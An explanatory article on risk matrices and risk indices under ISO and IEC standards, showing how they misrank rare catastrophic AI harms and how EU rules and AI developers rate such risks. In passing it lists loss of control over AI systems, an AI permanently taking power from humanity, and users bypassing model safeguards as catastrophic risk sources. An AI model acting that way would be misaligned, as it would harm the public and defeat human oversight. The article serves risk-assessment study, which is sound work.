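# Likelihood–consequence risk matrices and their limits for rare catastrophic AI harms

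## What a risk matrix is and how AI standards came to rely on it

A risk matrix is a grid for rating risks. One axis shows how likely an outcome is, the other shows how bad it would be, and each cell holds a rating such as low, medium or high. Organisations use matrices to sort long lists of risks quickly, so managers can see which need attention first. The formal name is consequence/likelihood matrix, but people also call it a heat map because the cells are usually coloured. The hypothetical example below rates harms by the number of deaths they would cause.

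| Likelihood in the coming year | Minor: fewer than 10 deaths | Serious: 10 to 100 deaths | Severe: more than 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: above 1 in 10 | Medium | High | High |
| Possible: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely: below 1 in 100 | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose an AI company wants to rate the risk that a malicious user makes a biological weapon with its model's help, releases the weapon and kills a very large number of people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks risks of this kind into a hazard (a model able to assist with such weapons), an event (the release) and a consequence (mass injury and death). The company's assessors expect far more than 100 deaths, so they pick the "severe" column. They put the chance for the coming year below 1 in 100, so they pick the "unlikely" row. This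 places the risk in the bottom right cell, which is rated medium.

The assessors can now compare that one-word rating with those of the company's other risks, from data leaks to lawsuits. Organisations often attach a rule to each cell, such as sending medium risks to a department head and high risks to the board, so that the rating also determines who hears about the risk and how soon.

### The basic terms

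ISO 31000, an international guideline on managing risk, defines likelihood as the chance of something happening. BSI's *Risk management* (2018) reproduces the guideline for British users. People can state a likelihood as a word ("unlikely"), a probability (0.005 for the coming year) or a frequency (once in 200 years). The standard uses "likelihood" instead of "probability" because English speakers often take "probability" to be strictly mathematical, and the term also had to cover rough verbal judgements.

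A consequence is the outcome of an event. In ISO 31000 it can be good, such as an unexpected profit, or bad, because the standard treats risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly to mean the size of the harm, such as twelve deaths or a loss of $3 million, and this is the useful sense for AI harms. "Severity" means the same thing. The rating is the priority level, colour or score that the matrix gives to a risk, which is "medium" in the example above.

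Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Where several outcomes are possible, it is the sum of those products:

expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

If a type of accident has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 50 people, the expected loss is 0.01 × 50, or half a death a year. If it also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people instead, that outcome adds 10 expected deaths a year. The total is then 10.5, almost all of it from the rare outcome.

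People can fill in a matrix without calculating expected losses, but expected loss is a useful outside check. If a matrix ranks one risk above another that has a larger expected loss, someone should be able to explain why. This check is open to dispute. IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques, warns that a single figure such as the expected value may give too little emphasis to extreme consequences. (The wording is available in Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), an identical national edition.) In the catalogue's own example, a planner preparing for fires has to consider the extreme fire as well as the expected one.

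An ordinal scale has levels in a definite order but no defined distances between them. Gold, silver and bronze medals, for example, show the order in which three runners finished but not how much time separated them. "Minor, serious, severe" is also an ordinal scale, unless someone attaches numbers to the words. On a logarithmic scale, each level is a fixed multiple of the one before, usually ten times. A consequence scale with points at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths is logarithmic and spans a ten-thousandfold range.

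According to Standards Malaysia's text, matrix designers will generally need tenfold steps on both axes for the scales to fit the data. The boundaries in the small matrix above follow that pattern (10 and 100 deaths, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10). If a company keeps the word labels but drops the numbers, it has gone back to a purely ordinal scale, even though the grid looks the same.

### Three standards and what each one does

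ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out a process for managing any type of risk in any organisation. IEC 31010, which the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes jointly with ISO, describes techniques for use within that process. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the process to AI.

The core of ISO 31000 is a sequence of four steps. The AI company from the opening example might first identify the risk by finding and describing it, in this case the risk that someone could use the model to help make a biological weapon. It would then analyse the risk by considering how the harm could come about, how large and how likely it would be, and how well the existing safeguards work. Third, it would evaluate the risk by comparing the result with criteria it had set beforehand for how much risk it will take. Finally, it would treat the risk. The options in BSI's text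 include dropping the activity, lowering the likelihood, reducing the consequences, sharing the risk through insurance, and making an informed decision to keep it. In practice, organisations repeat these steps many times, and they consult, monitor and keep records throughout.

ISO 31000 leaves the choice of technique open and allows an analysis to use words, numbers or both. Its bibliography has only one entry, IEC 31010, which covers the techniques themselves.

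IEC 31010 covers about forty techniques, from brainstorming to Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times with randomly varied inputs. The risk matrix appears in an informative annex, among the techniques for recording and reporting risks. The risk index, a related technique that combines numbers for several factors into one score, is grouped with the techniques for judging how significant a risk is. The standard offers guidance on choosing and applying techniques, and it does not require a matrix.

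Many draw one anyway, and the entry in Standards Malaysia's text helps explain why. A matrix is relatively easy to use, ranks risks quickly, gives a clear picture, and allows comparison between different types of harm, such as injuries and financial losses. The catalogue also recommends it when there is too little data for a detailed analysis or the matter does not justify the time. That makes a matrix seem well suited to AI, although the same entry says designers need some data to set realistic scales.

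The third document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is the AI standard, ISO/IEC 23894. It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance where AI requires it. For three of the eight general principles of risk management, it gives no AI-specific guidance beyond ISO 31000. The part on risk analysis has separate clauses on assessing consequences and assessing likelihood, according to the contents list from Standards Australia (2023).

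AI standards seem to have inherited the matrix from general risk management standards more than chosen it for AI. ISO/IEC 23894 takes its process from ISO 31000, which describes risk largely through consequences and likelihood and refers readers to IEC 31010 for methods. The matrix is the simplest method in IEC 31010 for showing those two quantities together. All three documents are guidance, so they don't oblige an AI company to use a matrix. But a company that follows them will end up with a likelihood and a consequence for each risk, which it can easily place on a matrix.

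Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as screening loan applications. Standards bodies developed most of them before frontier AI, the general-purpose models that can write software, hold conversations and assist with laboratory work. An assessor can list a loan-screening system's uses and most of the ways it could go wrong, but the same list for a general-purpose model has no obvious end.

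Revision has not closed the gap so far. The current edition of ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018) passed a review in 2023 and was still in force in July 2026, with the status "to be revised". A draft third edition went to a committee ballot on 7 January 2026. By June ISO had closed the comment period, but two stages remained before publication, so a new edition by the end of 2026 looks unlikely. The committee responsible for IEC 31010 (*Risk management*, 2019) decided to leave the second edition unchanged until 2027. The first edition of ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, was still the most recent one on sale in June 2026.

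### Why catastrophic AI harms are hard to rate

A catastrophic AI harm is very widespread harm that AI causes or enables, such as millions of deaths or a lasting breakdown of social order. Chin's definition is similar, referring to several million fatalities or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole long-term potential, are a subset. Chin examines six candidates: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI systems, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical risk. Three features make such harms hard to place in a risk matrix.

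No AI system has yet caused or enabled millions of deaths, so there are no past cases to count. A hospital, by contrast, can rate the risk of medication errors by counting last year's errors. A short period without an AI catastrophe is also weak evidence that one is unlikely. Suppose the true chance of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe were 1 in 20 each year. There would still be about an 81% chance of four years passing without one (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 each year, four years without one would be almost certain. Four such years therefore do little to distinguish between the two possibilities, although in the small matrix above the risk would be high in the first case and medium in the second.

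Other industries have estimated the chance of rare accidents without many past cases to count. Nuclear engineers traced how failures of individual parts could combine into an accident, and how the accident could unfold from there. Some AI assessors try something similar, but they have less data. Nuclear engineers can use known failure rates for parts such as pumps, while AI companies mostly have tests of what their models can do. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a test of capability does not directly measure risk. The risk from a model's skill in biology also depends on how many people would misuse it and how many of those would succeed, and the evidence on both is much thinner.

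A single risk can also have a wide range of possible severities. A released pathogen might fail to spread and kill nobody, or it might kill hundreds or millions. To use a matrix, an assessor has to choose one value from that range, and Standards Malaysia's text lists this as a limitation of the technique because the ranking depends on which value the assessor picks. It also recommends extending the consequence scale to the "maximum credible consequence". The operators of a chemical plant can work out that maximum from the quantity of gas in its tanks and the number of people living nearby. For AI, informed people disagree about whether the maximum is a bad industrial accident or the end of humanity. Even the word "catastrophic" covers anything from a few million deaths to about eight billion, a factor of more than a thousand. Some harms, such as the collapse of political order, can't be expressed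 as a number of deaths.

The third difficulty is that AI systems change quickly, so a rating can go out of date soon after the assessors agree on it. ISO/IEC's guidance gives this as a reason for extra vigilance. Developers keep retraining and refining their systems, some systems adapt on their own, and because the technology is new, historical information can be limited and expectations about the future can shift fast. A rating can go out of date even when the model stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues note that a test may understate what a system will do later, when users give it better tools, more attempts or more computing time. They also find that the speed of change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. An assessor who wants to rely on the experts' view of a risk may find that they have no shared view, or that it is based on older models.

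Other fields face each of these problems in a milder form. New drugs have short records, earthquakes vary enormously in severity, and computer viruses change from week to week. Assessors of catastrophic AI harms face all three problems at once, and the problems make each other worse. For example, the record stays short partly because the systems change before a longer one can build up.

IEC 31010 says the techniques it catalogues are most applicable where complexity is moderate and some information is available. For very novel and complex issues, with high uncertainty and little experience, it says conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful", and it advises using several of them to gain a partial understanding, then exercising judgement. BSI's text of ISO 31000 gives similar advice for severe events that are hard to quantify. Neither passage forbids a matrix, and a company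 with forty risks and a limited budget has to put them in some order. In the opening example, the matrix immediately gave a rating of "medium", but it remains unclear whether a tool built for sorting familiar risks can handle a risk like that one.

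## How a matrix or an index produces a rating

The designers of a risk matrix make many decisions that later look like findings about the risks. Under IEC 31010, they first define scales for consequence and likelihood, give each cell a priority and attach decision rules. Assessors then choose a consequence, judge how likely that consequence is and read off the rating.

### Designing the matrix

IEC 31010 gives incomplete sample scales instead of a finished matrix, because every organisation should fit the scales to its own objectives and data. In Standards Malaysia's text, the sample consequence scale for health and safety runs from multiple deaths down to injuries that need only first aid, and the levels in between are blank. The sample likelihood scale runs from "likely" (expected within weeks) to "remotely possible" (theoretically possible but extremely unlikely). Most scales have three,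 four or five levels.

That is restrictive for catastrophic harms if the designers also follow two of the standard's other rules, which call for tenfold steps and a top level at the maximum credible consequence. Suppose the AI company that rated the biological weapon risk draws a new matrix just for mass harm to the public and puts the maximum credible consequence at 10 million deaths. With five levels in tenfold steps, the lowest is 1,000 deaths. An accident that kills 50 people falls below the scale, so the company needs a second matrix for smaller harms and some way of comparing the two. It could add levels instead, but a scale from one death to all of humanity would need ten tenfold bands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives three to eight as typical.

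Another solution is to widen the steps. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use six severity levels in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". One of their examples for the first level is a new scam that steals about $20 million. An example for the fourth is $500 billion in damage, which is 25,000 times as much. That gap is too large for levels that each span a factor of ten. The sixth level includes an AI system that permanently takes power away from humanity. They defend coarse bands by arguing that events without a historical record don't allow precise probabilities.

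If an organisation would tolerate the worst consequence at some very low likelihood, its likelihood scale should extend down to that level. Otherwise, every activity that could have that consequence will be rated intolerable, whatever safeguards are in place.

Suppose the bottom likelihood row of the company's matrix is 1 in 100,000 a year. An event that would kill 10 million people then has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. If the directors would accept no more than one expected death a year, they need a row for 1 in 10 million, two rows further down. The rule doesn't work for directors who would accept no chance at all of killing 10 million people, because it applies only if some likelihood is low enough to accept.

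The standard adds that several risks can lead to the same consequence. If ten independent routes to a pandemic each have a likelihood of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one occurring is about 1 in 10,000. A company that judges each route separately can therefore accept all ten even if it would reject their combined risk.

The designers then give every cell a priority. The company's matrix might look like this, with a score from 1 to 5 for each level:

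| Likelihood in the coming year | 1: 1,000 deaths | 2: 10,000 deaths | 3: 100,000 deaths | 4: 1 million deaths | 5: 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 1 in 10 | Medium | High | High | Very high | Very high |
| 4: 1 in 100 | Medium | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| 3: 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 2: 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| 1: 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

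In this matrix, a tenfold step counts equally on both axes, so the cells on each diagonal from top left to bottom right share a rating. IEC 31010 also allows a matrix to give more weight to consequences or to likelihood, and its own example gives more weight to consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a matrix from an earlier issue of a British defence standard, with four classes from A (most serious) to D. In that matrix, a catastrophic accident never falls below class C, even in the lowest likelihood row, "incredible".

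The last step is to set decision rules. In this company, department heads approve medium risks, the board sees high ones, and a very high one stops the release of the model. IEC 31010 recommends testing a draft matrix to check that the resulting actions fit the organisation's attitude to risk. A good test here would be to ask the directors whether a department head should be able to approve a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths. The rating in the bottom right cell currently allows this, which the directors may not have noticed.

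### Rating a risk

Assessors first choose the consequence description that best fits the situation. They then estimate the likelihood of that consequence, which is usually lower than the likelihood of the event that causes it.

Suppose the company's assessors estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that, in the coming year, someone will release a pathogen made with the model's help. They think 1 release in 100 would kill about 10 million people. The likelihood of that outcome is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which puts the risk in the bottom right cell, rated medium. An assessor who mistakenly used the 1 in 1,000 chance of any release would place the risk two rows higher and rate it high.

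Choosing a different consequence also changes the rating, even though the assessors' beliefs about pathogens stay the same. If 1 release in 10 would kill about 10,000 people, the likelihood of that outcome is 1 in 10,000, and the rating is low. Under IEC 31010, assessors generally use the likelihood of the specified consequence, and they should interpret likelihood the same way for every risk they compare.

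They also need to agree on what the likelihood covers. The standard's example of a vague statement is a 5% chance that a supplier fails to deliver, which could mean 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects and doesn't specify a time period. An AI company has to decide whether the likelihood is per year or over a model's lifetime, and whether it covers only the company's own model or all similar ones. If ten companies each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster this year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 100, which is one row higher in the matrix.

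A rating also depends on what the assessor assumes about safeguards. Practitioners often distinguish inherent risk, which assumes that the safeguards fail, from residual risk, which assumes that they work as intended. If a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 attempts to misuse a model, the two ratings can be two rows apart. IEC 31010 says both terms are hard to define unambiguously, so it advises assessors always to state their assumptions about safeguards. Its guidance on risk registers, where organisations keep their ratings, adds that a rating should allow for the possibility that the safeguards fail.

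Once assessors have a consequence and a likelihood, they read the rating from the matching cell. The rating is coarse even if every estimate is sound. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that with tenfold bands on both axes, the expected loss can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell. In its guidance, the ministry recommends the matrix as an early sift to direct attention to the most significant issues, but advises against using it as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

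### Risk indices

A matrix combines two factors. Assessors often want to include more, which they can do with a risk index. In the simplest version, they score each factor, multiply the scores of those that raise the risk and divide by the scores of those that lower it. For example, an AI company could score a model's skill in biology at 4, the number of people with access at 3 and the strength of the safeguards at 2. The index would be 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. This number has no unit and is meaningful only when compared with the indexes of other risks scored the same way.

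IEC 31010 treats building an index as trial and error. Developers should try several ways of combining the scores and check the results on a system they understand well. Its examples are a disease index built from known risk factors, bush fire ratings built from humidity, wind and the dryness of the landscape, and credit scores. All three can be checked against many outcomes, because people fall ill, fires break out and borrowers default every year. Developers of an index for catastrophic AI harms have no such record of outcomes.

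AI assessors still build indices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's formula, in which risk is likelihood × severity × observability, with totals from 1 to 64. In a more detailed version, the developer multiplies frequency by the sum of duration and speed of onset, then by the sum of detectability and predictability. The reviewers could not tell how the developer scores each component, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation or check whether a score of 40 means greater risk than a score of 30.

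*CORTEX* (2025), a framework for rating the risks of AI systems in use, bases its likelihood scores on how often each type of failure appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The most frequent quarter get a 5, and rare or emerging types may get a 1 or 2. Assessors then multiply likelihood by impact, which also goes up to 5. A catastrophe without precedent could therefore get a low score, at most 10 out of 25, because of the lack of past reports. This is a reasonable way to rank familiar failures, and the framework adjusts the product in later steps. For unprecedented harms, though, the initial score assumes that the likelihood is low, when the likelihood is what assessors most need to find out.

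The formula used to combine likelihood and severity also affects how risks are ranked. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares several such formulas for medical AI. A simple average weights the two equally, while a quadratic formula gives severity more weight. There may be good reasons to prefer the quadratic formula, but they rest on priorities that can't be derived from the scores alone.

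### Why multiplying scores fails

IEC 31010's entry on indices describes how to combine ordinal scores with a formula, yet it also warns, "Mathematical formulae cannot be applied to ordinal scales." According to the standard, the numbers are there only to allow for manipulation, so developers must validate the finished index against real data.

In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) explains the warning using S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also allows addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division require a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, where zero means none and 10 is twice as much as 5.

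If the numbers 1 to 5 only label five levels in order, any other increasing set of numbers, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, would carry the same information. With the original numbers, a risk with the lowest likelihood and the highest consequence scores 1 × 5 = 5, below a risk in the middle of both scales, which scores 3 × 3 = 9. With the new numbers, the first risk scores 1 × 20 = 20 and the second still scores 9. The ranking has reversed although neither risk has changed, so the order of the products can't be a fact about the risks.

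Each level on the AI company's scales stands for a probability or a number of deaths, so the scales are not purely ordinal, and readers can check the multiplied scores against expected losses. The scores in brackets below come from the company's matrix.

| Risk | Likelihood in the coming year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Scores multiplied | Scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 (1) | 10 million (5) | 100 | 5 | 6 |
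| Middling risk | 1 in 1,000 (3) | 100,000 (3) | 100 | 9 | 6 |
| Smaller risk | 1 in 10,000 (2) | 100,000 (3) | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The rare catastrophe and the middling risk have the same expected loss, but multiplying their likelihood and consequence ratings gives the catastrophe a score of 5 and the middling risk a 9. The smaller risk has a tenth of that expected loss but scores 6, so a manager who worked down the list by score would deal with the catastrophe last.

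Adding the scores removes the fault. On a tenfold scale, one more point always means ten times as much, so the scores work as logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them. For the company's scales:

probability = 10^(likelihood score − 6)

deaths = 10^(consequence score + 2)

expected deaths a year = 10^(likelihood score + consequence score − 4)

A total of 6 therefore always means 100 (10²) expected deaths a year, and a total of 5 means 10. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them multiplies two logarithms, and the product doesn't correspond to any useful quantity.

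The error from multiplying also has a direction. Five cells in the company's matrix have an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. From the most likely to the least likely, their multiplied scores are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Multiplication favours risks that are middling on both scales over those at either extreme, and rare catastrophes are at an extreme by definition. Longer scales make this worse. With ten tenfold levels on each axis, the least likely and most severe risk scores 1 × 10 = 10. A risk at level 3 on one scale and level 4 on the other scores 12, although its expected loss is 10,000 times smaller. A company that extends its scales to make room for catastrophes, then multiplies the scores, will push them further down its list. (Misranking can also occur without multiplied scores, as later proofs about the matrix itself show.)

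Some industries already add scores instead of multiplying them. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, approved guidelines for safety assessment in 2002 and has revised them several times since, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by IACS, an association of the societies that set technical rules for ships. The guidelines' matrix, as the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces it, has seven frequency levels and four severity levels, and the index is the sum of the two. A catastrophic accident at the lowest frequency scores 1 + 4 = 5, the same as a moderate accident at frequency 3, which scores 3 + 2. Multiplying would have ranked the moderate accident higher, with 6 against 4. Carmakers who follow the safety standard ISO 26262 add three scores, for severity, exposure and how well a driver could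 control the situation. A total of 6 or less puts a hazard in the lowest risk class, and each point from 7 to 10 brings a stricter safety level.

Krisper also objects to adding scores, since addition isn't defined on ordinal scales either. He is right about bare ranks, because adding ranks numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 would reorder risks as arbitrarily as multiplying them. The objection seems too strong for scales on which every step is tenfold, because their scores are rounded logarithms with equal distances between them, and Stevens's classification allows addition on such a scale.

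The steps do have to be even, as one of Krisper's examples shows. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplication ranks the car higher, 6 to 4, although it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 litres a year, which is a mistake, but the plane would still leak more.) Addition gives both a 5, which is closer but still wrong. The frequency levels are daily, weekly, monthly and yearly, so one step up can mean anything from about four to twelve times as often. The top impact level covers everything above 10 litres, so a leak of 100 litres scores the same as a leak of 11.

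Ordinal scales can still be used to rank harms. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI harms, uses them because people can rank psychological, financial and physical harms by severity, even though putting a number on the distance between them may not be meaningful. A matrix can be built the same way if its designers rate each cell by judging how urgent that combination of likelihood and consequence is, without multiplying or adding scores. For poorly understood systems, IEC 31010 says an openly qualitative approach is usually preferable to numbers that suggest more accuracy than ordinal scales can provide.

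### The standard's own list of strengths and limitations

IEC 31010 lists ease of use as a strength of both tools, and says the index can also combine many factors into one score. It lists many more limitations than strengths, and several of the limitations are especially serious for catastrophic AI harms.

Some limitations arise in the design. Drawing a valid matrix takes expertise, and it is hard to find scales that suit a whole organisation or to word them so that everyone applies them in the same way. Under the rule about tolerable likelihoods, a properly calibrated matrix must also include rows for very low likelihoods. Assessors will struggle to use these rows because people find such likelihoods difficult to grasp. The AI company's directors might need to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, and few people have any feeling for the difference.

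Other problems arise when people use a matrix. The standard says that the technique is very subjective, that different people often give the same risk very different ratings, and that this leaves a matrix open to manipulation. The rating also depends on how someone describes the risk, since dividing it into more detailed scenarios gives each one a lower likelihood. A department head who wants to avoid a board meeting could therefore reach a lower rating in several ways, perhaps without realising it.

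Ratings also can't be added together, so although the company can see where each risk falls, it can't work out its total risk from the matrix. The matrix doesn't show whether twenty low risks are equivalent to a medium one, or whether they should worry the board more than a single high risk. It can show injuries and financial losses side by side, but the standard also lists the difficulty of combining or comparing risk levels across such categories as a limitation.

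The main concern with indices is missing evidence. Often no underlying model shows whether each scale is linear or logarithmic, or how to combine the factors, and in that case the standard describes the rating as "inherently unreliable". If nobody has validated the index properly, its results can be meaningless. They are still numbers, though, so someone may later use them in a cost-benefit analysis as if they measured a quantity of harm.

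Even if the arithmetic is correct, a simple product of likelihood and consequence does not distinguish between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance with the same score, as the standard points out. The standard allows users to weight one of the two factors to compensate, but advises caution. It also warns that expected values can underplay extreme consequences, yet its catalogue does not include techniques for dealing with extreme values, according to Standards Malaysia's text.

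## How AI law, guidance and developers use the ratings

IEC 31010 is only guidance, so companies can ignore it, but likelihood and severity are also part of European law. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk by combining how probable a harm is with how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). This definition is narrower than the one in ISO 31000, which also covers good outcomes.

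The Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. An assessor could multiply them, place them on a matrix or describe them side by side. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1 in 1 million chance of 10 million deaths both have an expected loss of ten deaths, and the definition doesn't settle whether one is the greater risk. Numbers also may not suit every harm the Act covers. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a summary of a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the word "risk" implies a quantity, while the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which call for a more qualitative judgement.

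Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Examples in SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a legal news item, include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have covered new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. Developers can choose their own method of assessment, so the law doesn't require a matrix.

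California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical limit on risk would make violations easier to prove, which may discourage developers from publishing such a limit.

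### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, gives more detailed instructions. Independent experts prepared it, and the Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and neither Meta nor NVIDIA is on the list.

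Signatories to that chapter commit to a cycle much like the one in ISO 31000, which they repeat with added safeguards until the systemic risks are acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the analysis includes an estimate of the probability and severity of harm for each risk. Signatories can express it as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats", using words, numbers or both. The code gives three examples:

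- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high"
- a matrix in numbers, such as "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage"

There is no example of a probability distribution. The matrix examples are also incomplete as ratings, because each gives a row and a column but no priority level, so a reader can't tell how seriously the company takes the risk. A bare score such as "moderate" gives a level but omits the estimates behind it.

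The AI company from the earlier examples could report its biological weapon risk in any of these forms. It could choose "medium", though a range of probabilities paired with a range of deaths would be far more informative. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the code's approach to risk modelling and estimation a major advance on current practice, and describes the estimates as quantifying probability and severity. The approach may well be an advance, but the code does not require the estimates to be numerical.

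Ziosi and colleagues also say the code lacks specific guidance on how to present estimates in a form that decision-makers can use without hiding the uncertainty. One risk may also consist of many interacting scenarios, and it is unclear how to express those in a single measure. The code is more explicit about uncertainty in forecasts. Signatories must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, and they must give the assumptions and uncertainties behind that forecast. The measure on risk estimates has no such requirement, although signatories must justify their estimates when they report them.

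Companies submit the estimates in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, normally by the time they put a model on the market. The report also compares the risk after safeguards with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. These correspond roughly to residual and inherent risk.

The code sets no probability, severity or matrix cell that would be unacceptable, so a high risk estimate doesn't automatically stop a release. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and they base that judgement on tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". They can add risk estimates to the tiers, but capability tiers are compulsory for the risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also consider the rest of their analysis and leave a safety margin, for example in case their tests understate what the model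 can do or users get around its safeguards. A company could therefore rate a risk as unlikely but high-impact, then decide on the release mainly from capability tests.

### Proposals for adapting the matrix

Two years before the code, Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They "strongly recommend" the matrix to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks). But they warn that even all ten techniques together would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

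Some of their changes concern the top of the severity scale. They start from safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf's 2023 matrix for societal risks from AI, in which "catastrophic" begins at a single death. The category also includes permanent total disability, significant loss of systems or assets, and irreversible environmental damage. That top level is reasonable for a factory robot, which can't kill millions of people, but for a general-purpose model it puts one fatal accident in the same category as a pandemic.

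Koessler and Schuett use "catastrophic risk" much as Chin does, for harms on the scale of several million deaths. That is millions of times the threshold for the matrix's "catastrophic" column, which is one death. They suggest adding a "global" level above "catastrophic" but don't specify how many deaths it would take. If "global" began at a million deaths, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would still be in the same column as an accident that killed one.

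They also suggest giving consequence more weight than likelihood, because catastrophic AI risks are so uncertain. In their example, a risk with "global" consequences can have top priority even if its likelihood is only third-highest on the scale. A risk with the third-highest consequence gets second-highest priority even at the highest likelihood.

In the AI company's five-by-five matrix, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 100,000 deaths are both high risks, and each has an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. The new weighting would make the first a very high risk and stop the release, while the second would still go to the board.

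Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for this, since the true likelihood could be lower than the estimate as well as higher. A stronger reason is that nobody can undo a mistake that kills 10 million people. Either way, the example leaves open the bottom two rows, where the rarest catastrophes fall.

A more radical option is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, a weakness that leaves a system open to harm. Assessors would rate vulnerability as high, medium or low, based mainly on what safeguards exist and how well they work. They could also consider whether the threat comes from inside or outside, whether it is deliberate, and how quickly the harm would develop. In the biological weapon case, the company would rate how easily someone could get past its safeguards, which it can at least test, instead of guessing how many people will try to build such a weapon.

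Rating vulnerability instead of likelihood makes the rating easier to support with evidence, but it leaves out part of the risk. Suppose ten people a year try to get around one safeguard and 10,000 try to get around another that is equally weak. Both have the same vulnerability, but the second will probably fail far more often. Without a likelihood, assessors also can't calculate an expected loss to check the ranking against. And if they combine several weighted criteria into one vulnerability score, which Koessler and Schuett allow, they have built a risk index and need to validate it like any other.

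The remaining proposal is to rate the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe, because catastrophes can be hard to compare and their likelihoods may be highly speculative. A trillion deaths would clearly be worse than 100 million, but either is much harder to compare with lasting environmental damage or with a society in which misinformation has corrupted public knowledge. A company could break down "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" into the ways users might bypass particular safeguards, and rate those. It would have to use a similar level of detail for every risk, because splitting a risk more finely lowers the rating of each part.

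### Developers that rate likelihood and severity

Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, rates four harms in the first version of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*:

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination when a model summarises job applicants' CVs | High | High |
| Insecure code that a model writes for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
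| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Code for spreading malware | Low | High to very high |

Cohere describes the ratings as illustrative and limits them to business use. It adds that the same models would have a different risk profile in a public chatbot. The table has no column for overall priority, so a reader can't tell whether discrimination or malware would come first.

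Cohere justifies its high likelihood rating for discrimination by citing the large body of research on it. Research can show that a harm is common, but the amount of research is a poor measure of how common it is. A harm could look unlikely only because few people have studied it.

Cohere also uses the state of the research to decide which risks to consider. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes its explanation that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with autonomous and self-replicating models, because studies of their likelihood are limited in methodological maturity. This choice is understandable for a company that sells office software, but it leaves some of the rarest and most severe harms without a rating.

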